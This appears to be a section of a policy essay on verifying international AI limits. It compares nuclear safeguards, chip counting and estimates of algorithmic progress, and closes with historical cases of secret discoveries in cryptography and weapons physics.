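Inspectors' longest test in this area was in Iran. Western governments had given the IAEA documents, including more than a thousand pages on alleged weapons studies, and the agency spent years comparing them with other evidence. In its final assessment in December 2015, it concluded that Iran had run a co-ordinated set of activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some had continued afterwards. It found that the work hadn't gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills, and it found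 no credible sign of the work after 2009.

According to the assessment, Iran made computer models of a nuclear explosive before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Inspectors reached their conclusion at least six years after the last calculations. They called the calculations incomplete and fragmented, and noted that some of the modelling could also apply to conventional explosives. No camera or swipe sample had detected the calculations. The case rested mainly on documents and other intelligence, which Iran dismissed as forgeries.

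Even at a physical site, inspectors may learn little. The IAEA suspected that Iran had built a large steel chamber for explosive tests at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, and asked to visit the building in early 2012. Satellite images then showed demolition and earthworks. When the agency obtained samples in 2015, the chamber wasn't there. The samples contained two particles that seemed to be processed natural uranium, too few to prove that anyone had used nuclear material in the building. The agency said that Iran's activities at the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

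The nuclear agreement that Iran reached with six world powers in 2015 banned some weapons research, including the use of computer models to simulate a nuclear explosive. It allowed monitored exceptions for certain explosives equipment, but set out no particular method for checking the ban on modelling. An inspector would have had to find the right program on the right computer, or someone willing to talk about it. The modelling ban is probably the closest nuclear diplomacy has come to limiting algorithmic research, and it relied on the agreement's limits on uranium and plutonium to keep secret modelling from leading to a weapon.

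### From gaseous diffusion to the centrifuge

Iran could do little with a weapon design while inspectors were watching its uranium. But how well inspectors can watch uranium also depends on the technology used to enrich it (to raise its share of uranium-235 above the natural 0.7%).

For decades after the Second World War, the United States enriched its uranium mainly by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules with the lighter uranium-235 pass through slightly more often. Each barrier separates so little that the gas has to go through thousands of stages, each with a compressor. The first large diffusion plant, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was a U-shaped building with arms about half a mile long. A gas centrifuge separates far more at each stage by spinning the gas in a fast rotor, which drives the heavier molecules towards the wall.

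Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Diffusion takes roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit and a modern centrifuge roughly 50. Producing one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 5,400 units, if the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. Spread over a year, this comes to

- 5,400 × 2,400 kWh ≈ 13 million kWh, or a steady 1.5 megawatts, for diffusion
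- 5,400 × 50 kWh ≈ 270,000 kWh, or a steady 31 kilowatts, for centrifuges

The second figure is about what two dozen American homes use. A centrifuge plant of this size can fit into an ordinary industrial building, and neither its heat nor its power supply would reveal it. Iran built one for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had found it.

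The centrifuge is a close nuclear parallel to software progress, since it yields the same product as the older process with about a fiftieth of the electricity. It would have defeated a treaty that relied on spotting large power supplies, without anyone breaking a rule. Safeguards survived because the new process still needed the same uranium, but they became weaker against a state with its own undeclared supply of uranium. Lyman reports that even the IAEA's director of safeguards had conceded that wider access rights couldn't ensure that inspectors would discover every secret plant.

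### The plan of 1946

American officials had doubted from the beginning that inspection would be enough. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 for a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson. The consultants concluded that inspectors alone could not police the competition if nations remained rivals in developing atomic energy.

They proposed instead to put the dangerous work under an international Atomic Development Authority. As *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sets out, it would control the raw materials, the production plants and research on nuclear explosives. Nations could keep the rest, including most research and the safer reactors, under licences and moderate controls. Inspectors would still look for illegal work, mainly in mining, but their task would be much easier. A uranium mine under national control would itself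 be a violation, so they would not have to guess what the government meant to do with the ore. Acheson's committee agreed, writing in its covering letter to the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that it saw "little hope" in an agency with only police-like powers.

The consultants, among them Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the first bombs, knew that material was only part of the problem. They counted knowledge as part of the American monopoly, from pure theory to "the intimate practical details of know-how", and warned that passing on any of it could speed up a rival's programme. Explosives research was the only kind of research they wanted to hand over completely to the international authority. They did not suggest that inspectors could verify that national laboratories were not doing it, and secret research would have remained just as hard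 to detect under their plan.

The United States presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The safeguards that states later accepted left mines and plants under national control and relied on inspection, which the consultants had thought insufficient. These safeguards have worked well enough to be some evidence against the consultants' view, but most of the states under full inspection had already agreed to give up nuclear weapons.

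### Where the comparison with AI misleads

Leaders of AI companies often compare their technology to nuclear weapons, and several writers objected to the comparison in 2026. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear analysts Ankit Panda and James McKeon complain that people who work on AI verification confuse two systems. The IAEA checks within a state that its civil nuclear programme really is civil. Arms control verification checks whether two or more states are keeping their promises to each other. This can be very intrusive, as under the missile treaty, or entirely remote, as with the test-ban network.

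The big American reprocessing plants at Hanford and Savannah River belonged to the weapons programme, and Ehinger and Johnson note that the IAEA didn't inspect them. An "IAEA for AI" on the same pattern would inspect everyone except the leaders. A limit on the leading AI developers in the United States and China would be more like an arms control treaty, in which each side wants to check the other.

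Panda and Christopher LaRoche, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argue more broadly in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that nuclear material is far easier to track than the components of AI. The essay appeared in Russian as Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The problem of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI"). States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies build most AI, for profit and faster than governments can regulate it. Nuclear technology has fairly few uses, while AI is spreading through almost the whole economy. A Bulgarian summary, Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне* ("Luck may run out"), adds that AI models can be copied, transferred and adapted. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to the public release of a model that anyone can use and improve.

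The point about tracking is strongest for algorithms and weights, which are nonrival, and much weaker for chips, the nearest counterpart to fissile material. Panda and LaRoche's other main complaint is that the analogy credits nuclear governance with successes that experts still dispute. The cases of Tokai, Thorp and Parchin support this complaint. Although nuclear material is heavy, radioactive and conserved, inspectors have needed years to settle some questions and have had to leave others open.

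The critics still see value in the nuclear experience. In the notes to their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) put domestic AI governance ahead of international frameworks. Panda and McKeon urge researchers to prepare technical methods now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose regular exchanges between verification experts. They also argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political.

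In the test-ban talks of early 1963, War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Washington wanted seven. Some inspections were necessary because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no seismologist had calculated either number. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it feared. The treaty the two sides signed that summer left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors on the ground.

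## Why chips can be counted and software progress must be inferred

An inspector applying nuclear methods to AI would start with the chips, because they are physical objects made in a few very complex factories. The table compares chips with fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and with algorithms.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
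| Conserved quantity | Mass, apart from known nuclear reactions and decay | Number of chips, apart from new production and breakage | None, because anyone can make another copy |
| Emissions or power draw | Neutrons and gamma rays, though uranium emits few | About 700 watts for a busy H100, which ends up as heat | None from the idea itself |
| Specialised facilities | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Chip factories and large data centres | None |
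| Narrow supply chain | Few states can enrich or reprocess | One company makes most of the advanced chips | Any capable researcher may find one |
| Possibility of destruction | Operators can dilute uranium or burn plutonium in a reactor | A shredder is enough | Practically impossible once several people know it |

Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because an inspector can count them and read their serial numbers, whereas plutonium powder can stick in pipes and a scale can read 1% too high. But factories keep making more chips, thousands of ordinary businesses want them, and a data centre gives off much the same heat whatever its chips are calculating.

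### What makes compute governable

The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for basing verification on compute. Developers of leading models need it, and the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large quantities are detectable because they fill whole data centres. Compute is excludable, since a government can stop a sale or refuse access to a machine. It is quantifiable, for example in operations per second. Finally, production is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a register of new chips could begin with a single manufacturer.

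Larger training runs are easier to detect. The next table assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at ordinary efficiency, draws 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server's power, and rents for $3 an hour.

| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 96,000 | 125 megawatts | $208 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 960 | 1.25 megawatts | $2.1 million |
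| 10²² FLOP | 10 | 13 kilowatts | $21,000 |

Satellites can photograph the buildings that house the largest of these runs, but the smallest would fit on two servers in a storeroom and draw about as much power as five electric ovens.

When the total number of chips is known, inspectors can put an upper limit on secret computing, which is more useful for ruling out large training runs than small ones. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95,000. If the other 5,000 are H100s, they can perform at most about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That rules out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP within the year but leaves room for about 60 runs of 10²⁴. To rule out even one run of 10²⁴, the inspectors would have to account for all but about 80 chips.

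It also depends on the total being right. If a government's estimate of a million chips is 1% too low, it has missed 10,000 chips, enough to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in three days. The UN board warns that smugglers may divert chips before they are installed at a secure site, and that developers may rent data centres in other countries. Harack and colleagues conservatively assume that developers will learn to spread a large run over many small data centres with little loss, so inspectors would have to watch the small ones too.

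Even a perfect count shows only where the chips are. The UN board describes tamper-detecting power meters that inspectors could fit to existing hardware, but says they can't verify what the chips are computing.

Unlike chips, ideas have no total against which a laboratory's declaration can be checked. A laboratory that has declared a hundred training methods could discover another without creating a discrepancy in anyone's accounts. Its researchers need compute for experiments, but the same thousand chip-hours might produce three useful insights or none.

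### Software progress as a remainder

Since nobody can count ideas, analysts estimate their combined effect. They collect test scores, release dates and training compute for a set of models, then estimate how much of the improvement in scores came from extra compute. They attribute the rest to software.

Economists have long estimated technical progress in whole countries the same way, as the growth that measured inputs leave unexplained. In 1957 Robert Solow found that additional machinery and buildings explained only about an eighth of the increase in American output per hour of work, which had doubled in 40 years. He attributed the remainder to technical change. The method's weakness is that the remainder contains everything the analyst failed to measure, including any errors in the figures for capital or, for AI, compute.

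Analysts usually express the result as effective compute:

effective compute = A × C

C is the compute spent, and A is the compute an older recipe needs for a given result divided by the compute the current recipe needs for the same result. If last year's recipe needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and this year's needs 2 × 10²³, A is 5. A developer that spends 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe has 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute.

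Outsiders have to work backwards from the scores. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that the best score rises by 15 points in a year in which developers also use ten times as much compute. Compute explains 10 of the points, which leaves 5 for software. The gain from software is then

A = 10^(points left over / points per tenfold increase in compute) = 10^(5/10) ≈ 3.2

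But if a tenfold increase in compute adds only 5 points, the other 10 must come from software, and A becomes 10^(10/5), or 100. The scores and the compute are the same in both cases, but changing the assumed effect of compute makes the estimate of software progress about 30 times as large.

### Four ways to measure the rate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They used about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They started from a formula in which the loss falls as a model gets more weights (N) and more training tokens (D). They then let both count for more each year:

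effective N = N × e^(a × years), effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose among them mainly by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. They found the familiar halving time of about eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a roughly threefold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it stops in 2023 and deliberately leaves out post-training, which produced the advances behind reasoning models.

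The series is hard to extend because models soon get nearly everything right on any one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by combining 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. It places each model's ability and each test's difficulty on the same scale, so that a model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

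To separate compute from software, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models within a generation share a recipe but differ in size, so the differences in their scores should come from compute. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points on the new scale. The best models also gained about 0.30 points a year that compute did not explain, which gives

10^(0.30/0.39) ≈ 6

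or a sixfold gain each year. The uncertainty is enormous, however. Using Llama 2 alone, the team got a factor of 4, and using Llama 3.1 alone, a factor of 20. The full range was 1 to 50. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out. Each generation contributed only four models.

The fastest of the main estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls after someone has first reached it. This differs from how fast better software advances the best models, and it may matter more for an agreement meant to keep existing capabilities from spreading.

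MIRI took a series of scores on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. For each score, it found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median efficiency gain was 16 times a year. The mean, weighted by the analyst's judgement of which scores were most informative, was 57 times, rounded to 60 in the title. Results for individual scores ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Overall, MIRI expected a gain of 20 times in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

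A critic commenting on the full version of the MIRI post suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figure because their developers had used an unusual amount of compute for the results they got. When the analyst repeated the calculation without those models, the weighted mean fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly train for the tests, but also predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. The analyst considered that quite likely, and both agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up.

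Followers have an advantage over leaders because they can distil a better model that already exists. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30 times leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The essay, written by a contributor to several of the published estimates, estimates that overall software progress is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

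### Gains that depend on the size of the run

All of these estimates treat software progress as a single multiplier that applies to every training run. An MIT-led team tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade.

Most of the improvements each cut compute by less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. To reach an easy target, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

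At a harder target, which took more compute to reach, the transformer's advantage grew to 29 times. Removing the improvements that came after the first transformers hardly changed this growth, so it seems to come from the basic design. The team extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data added a further factor of 3.7. With everything else included, the total gain was about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been about 20 times, or 1.3 times a year.

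If this is right, part of what analysts record as software progress comes from buying more chips. Suppose a company adopts the transformer and then only increases the size of its training runs each year. Its advantage over an LSTM will still grow, and an analyst who compares its models with LSTMs will report steady progress in algorithms. The MIT team calculated that such an analyst could measure growth of about 63% a year, while one who compared the same models with an ordinary transformer would measure none. A limit on compute would therefore also stop some of the software progress.

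The evidence is limited for such a large conclusion. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate. The total also leaves out gains from better selection of training data, because the team considered the published estimates too uncertain.

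| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Best models on 38 tests | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2–200× around an overall view of 20× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Training at about 10²² FLOP, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Depends on a long extrapolation |
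| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

### Why public data leave so much room

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the rows of the table measure different things. Matching estimates can mislead for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates of progress by a factor of about 3 or 4 a year, and argues that two concern the cost of training while the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

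Even analysts who ask the same question have poor data. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used for their best models, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the figures for models since 2024 as uncertain. If an analyst's estimate of a model's compute is three times too high, the model's software will look three times worse than it is. Extrapolating from a short period magnifies such errors. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. The two companies probably had software of different quality to begin with.

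Differences between companies also complicate the larger studies. The 2024 estimate assumed that everyone had equally good software at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could greatly change the result, and Epoch AI accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Compute and software have also improved together. If every new model used both more chips and a better recipe, the data would show their combined effect but not how much each contributed. The Llama models mattered so much to the 2025 estimate because they are among the few cases in which outsiders can see what extra compute does when the recipe stays the same.

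Estimates of software progress also depend on the performance target the analyst chooses. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that a lower target would have made the improvement look smaller, because old designs could reach it with a little more compute. With a very high target, nearly all the improvement is attributed to algorithms, because the old designs could not have reached it with any realistic amount of compute.

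Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the usual name for the remainder, "algorithmic progress", is misleading because much of the improvement comes from cleaner and better-chosen training data. Patel and Han tested a similar idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by comparing changes in model design between GPT-2 and the more recent OLMo-2 with changes in public training data since 2019. They found that the data had contributed more, but warn against concluding that the work on models was much less important. The distinction matters for an agreement on research because a rule about new architectures or optimisers would miss much of the progress.

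A company can measure its own software progress much more directly than outsiders can. It can train models of several sizes with last year's recipe and with this year's, then compare how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same performance. Outsiders need either those results or reliable compute figures. An agreement that made developers report their training compute would also improve estimates of their software progress, at least for models that outsiders could test.

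Outsiders would still struggle to notice a change of pace quickly. Ho and colleagues (2025) simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of model improvement. With moderate noise, their method detected it within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. A government could treat such a result as a reason to investigate, but not as proof that a rival had found a better algorithm.

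### How quickly a fixed limit loses its force

Plans for limiting AI often cap the compute used in a training run. For example, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring those above 10²². They recognise that software progress will make such limits less effective.

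The two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. If software improves r times a year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP will take 10²² after

t = log 100 / log r

years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. The table applies the formula to the main estimates. It also shows how soon a model as good as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to Scher and colleagues, would fit under the upper limit.

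| Software gain per year | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² | Time for R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 15 months |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 9 months |
| 16× | 1.7 years | 6 months |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 4 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could have matched R1 within the limit by about April 2026, counting from R1's release in January 2025.

The calculation's most important assumption is that the gains carry over to small runs. A method that saves a factor of 100 at 10²⁶ FLOP may save much less at 10²². The MIT estimate helps because it applies to runs of almost exactly the smaller size. At 2.1 times a year, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take 6.2 years. That is probably too slow, since the estimate leaves out gains from better data and any progress since 2023.

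Other evidence about small models suggests faster progress. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. The winning time in the NanoGPT speedrun fell about 35-fold in 25 months, or 5.5-fold a year, on runs far smaller than 10²² FLOP. However, the speedrun measures time rather than FLOP, so some of its gains come from using the chips better, and its contestants all worked on one narrow target. Neither record proves that small runs can match today's best models, but both make it hard to believe that software progress at small scale is negligible.

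The catch-up rates of 16 and 60 also assume that followers can learn from developers who are ahead of them. If an agreement stopped all large training runs, developers could go on distilling existing strong models, but no stronger ones would appear. Catch-up progress could therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for today's best capabilities without producing anything better. The slower rates of progress at the frontier are more relevant to the danger that somebody will surpass today's best models while staying within the limit.

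An agreement might slow research, particularly if it restricted the compute for experiments. Secrecy could also keep a new method from most developers who want it. But a limit on training compute doesn't cover the compute a model uses to answer questions. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much on some difficult tests as they would have with about ten times the training compute, though such models are more expensive to run.

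The members could lower the limit every year to keep pace with software progress. If efficiency improved 6 times a year, they would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year, and to less than 3 × 10²² after two. They would have to base each cut on estimates of progress that range from 2 to 60 times a year, and each cut would bring more universities and small companies under the rules. Lower limits would also make violations harder to find, because a month-long run just above 10²⁴ FLOP needs nearly a thousand H100s, while one just above 10²² FLOP needs about ten.

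## Secret discoveries in cryptography and fission research

Outsiders estimate software progress from models they can test, so their estimates exclude methods that a laboratory has found but not yet used. They don't know how many such methods exist today. For a few older secret discoveries, historians now know when each was made, when outsiders caught up, and what outsiders could have noticed earlier.

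### Three mathematicians at GCHQ

In the 1960s the British armed forces struggled to distribute keys, the secret numbers needed to encrypt and read messages. It seemed obvious that sender and recipient had to share a secret before they could communicate safely. James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ stopped believing this when he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report. It proposed that the recipient of a phone call add noise to the line while the other person spoke and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only the mixture, even though the speakers had shared no secret beforehand.

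In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work in a similar way. He proved within minutes that it could in principle, and wrote a secret report in January 1970. His proof used look-up tables far too large for anyone to build.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, which he described in a report of November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and announces only their product N. Anyone can then encrypt a message M by calculating

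C = the remainder when Mᴺ is divided by N

With P = 5 and Q = 7, N is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18. The recipient uses the primes to work out the decryption step, which is to raise 18 to the fifth power and divide by 7. The remainder is 2, the original message. (Larger messages need a similar step with the other prime.) An eavesdropper would first have to split N into its primes, which is easy for 35 but not for a number hundreds of digits long. A third colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a way for two people to agree on a secret number over an open line, but didn't write it up until August 1976, long after he had thought of it.

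Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman knew nothing of this work when they proposed public-key cryptography in June 1976. That November they published a method almost identical to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with RSA in April 1977, and Cocks's method is a special case of it. GCHQ did not publicly disclose the work until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

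Outsiders had almost nothing to notice, because GCHQ hadn't used the idea. Williamson wrote in one of his reports that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. In *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, the journalist Duncan Campbell argues that secrecy kept Williamson from getting that help. According to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's newsletter Crypto-Gram (1998), the first military device with public-key cryptography was a telephone from the mid-1980s.

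The only trace of the earlier discovery was what people said about it. In the early 1980s Diffie heard that Bobby Inman, director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had claimed in a speech that his agency had discovered the method first. In September 1982 Diffie went to see Ellis in Cheltenham. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner from the NSA's history centre, recounts the evening from Ellis's classified memo. In a pub, Diffie asked how Ellis had come to invent non-secret encryption, and Ellis replied "that is what you did". Diffie had found the right man 15 years before the announcement, but he left without confirmation.

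GCHQ's account also depends on GCHQ's own papers. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained that the agency had released only electronic versions, which someone could have altered. However, Bomgardner describes an NSA memo of October 1976 that credits Williamson with a top-secret paper from 1974. The NSA is a close ally of GCHQ, so the memo isn't fully independent evidence, but it makes it unlikely that GCHQ invented the story in the 1990s. Diffie also accepts GCHQ's claim.

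### What outsiders could see in DES

IBM, by contrast, built its secret into a product that anyone could examine. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and the bank's computer. IBM's solution became an American national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design.

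DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key and passes the result through eight tables called S-boxes, each turning six bits into four. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Combining both messages with the same key leaves their difference unchanged, so the attacker can follow the difference into the tables without knowing the key. A table is weak if one input difference often produces the same output difference.

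The IBM team knew this method by 1974 and called it the "T attack", according to Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. Don Coppersmith was one of the designers. For any input difference, 32 pairs of inputs are possible, and the team allowed no more than eight of them to give the same output difference. They also arranged the tables so that the attacker's best pattern would survive two rounds with a probability of only 35/8,192. Over twelve rounds, the number an attacker has to get through, this becomes

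(35/8,192)⁶ ≈ 1 in 160 trillion

The attacker would therefore need the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of his own choosing.

After talks with the NSA, IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have helped other countries. Coppersmith names ten developers and mentions several consultants, and some NSA staff must also have known. The secret held until around 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published their own version. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes an attack that could break DES shortened to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. Biham and Shamir later extended the attack to all 16 rounds, but it needed far too many messages to be practical.

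The published S-boxes had contained evidence of IBM's knowledge all along. In 1976 a Stanford group including Diffie and Hellman worked out several of the design rules from the tables alone, but they didn't know the attack that the rules were meant to stop. Many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a trap door in the cipher. The agency had, after all, tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 before settling on 56, according to an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL. Once cryptographers knew of the attack, they could see that the S-boxes resisted it much better than random tables would, which strongly suggested that IBM had known about it. Coppersmith confirmed this four years later. He had an interest in defending his own design, but anyone can check how well the tables resist the attack.

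### Papers missing from the journals

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without being struck by a neutron, according to the Nuclear Museum. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he looked through some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The story of the missing articles appears in Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913").

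He was right. The American journal *Physical Review* held back papers on the discovery of plutonium until after the war (APS News, 2024).

Flerov could draw his conclusion because physicists had previously published a lot about fission. As late as February 1941, Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, cited "numerous recent research papers", most of them from abroad, to argue for military use of atomic energy. If a batch of journals normally contained an average of four fission papers, appearing independently, the chance of finding none would be e⁻⁴, or about 2%. That makes an accident unlikely, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as physicists leaving fission for radar. Flerov needed to know the field well enough to judge that they wouldn't all have dropped it. Even then, he couldn't learn how to build a bomb from the absence of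 papers.

Popular accounts may also give Flerov's letter too much credit. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) describes intelligence files from 1941 to 1946 that Russia released in 1992, so Moscow had a source besides the letter. Scientific Russia itself says the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

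Ellis's discovery left no such gap in the literature, because nobody had published on public-key cryptography before him. AI laboratories are more like the fission physicists, because they publish less than they used to.

### Reading a bomb from its fallout

A nuclear test in the open air scatters debris from the weapon around the world. American scientists studied the fallout from the first Soviet test in 1949. Vannevar Bush, who headed the panel that reviewed their findings, later testified that they had learned a good deal about the type of bomb and how it was made. In 1953 they could tell from fallout that the bomb the Soviets tested that August was not a true hydrogen bomb.

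It is less clear whether fallout can reveal a design idea. In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way to make a hydrogen bomb work. In the version the Americans adopted, radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel before the fuel ignites. The first full test, called Mike, took place in the Pacific in November 1952. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argue that fallout from Mike may have given Soviet scientists the idea. They rely largely on the physicist Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war.

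Fallout certainly revealed the compression. In 1955 American scientists reported finding the new element fermium in Mike's debris, in a form that uranium could produce only by absorbing 17 neutrons. A 1962 paper put the number of neutrons at two moles or more per square centimetre (a mole is 6 × 10²³ particles). De Geer (1991), in *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, calculates from this how dense the fuel must have been:

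- If fusion supplied about 5,000 kilotons of the explosion, it burned about 60 kg of deuterium and released about 10,000 moles of neutrons.
- At two moles per square centimetre, the surface of the fuel was 5,000 square centimetres, which is a sphere with a radius of 20 cm.
- Sixty kilograms in that sphere has a density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre, about 13 times that of liquid deuterium.

If only 10 to 20% of the fuel burned, as Lars-Erik De Geer thinks reasonable, the fuel was compressed by a factor of about 65 to 130. Anyone could have done this calculation in 1962, but the public didn't know how the weapon achieved the compression until about 1979. De Geer worked at a Swedish defence institute that understood the need for compression but still didn't work out the method.

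De Geer thinks leftover plutonium was the better clue. If the fission bomb sat right beside the fusion fuel, the neutrons would destroy at least 91% of the bomb's plutonium. Yet after a Chinese test in 1976, he attributes about 16% of the plutonium in the debris to the fission bomb, or nearly 8 kg. The two parts must therefore have been far apart or heavily shielded. But De Geer first wrote this up in 1981, a year after the US government declassified the basic idea, and he describes his reasoning as working backwards from it.

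A Soviet report makes the Mike story less likely. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes its work on the American tests of 1954 as the first systematic study of American bombs. The researchers had collected debris from Mike only in March 1953, and had about a hundredth of what they needed for a full isotopic analysis. For the 1954 tests, Soviet planes flew 390,000 km, partly over China. The researchers measured the ratio of uranium-237, which fast neutrons from fusion produce, to barium-140, an ordinary fission product. It was 0.16 for a regular atomic bomb and between 0.9 and 1.9 for the American bombs, so fusion had clearly taken place. But their questions were about the type of bomb and its materials, not compression.

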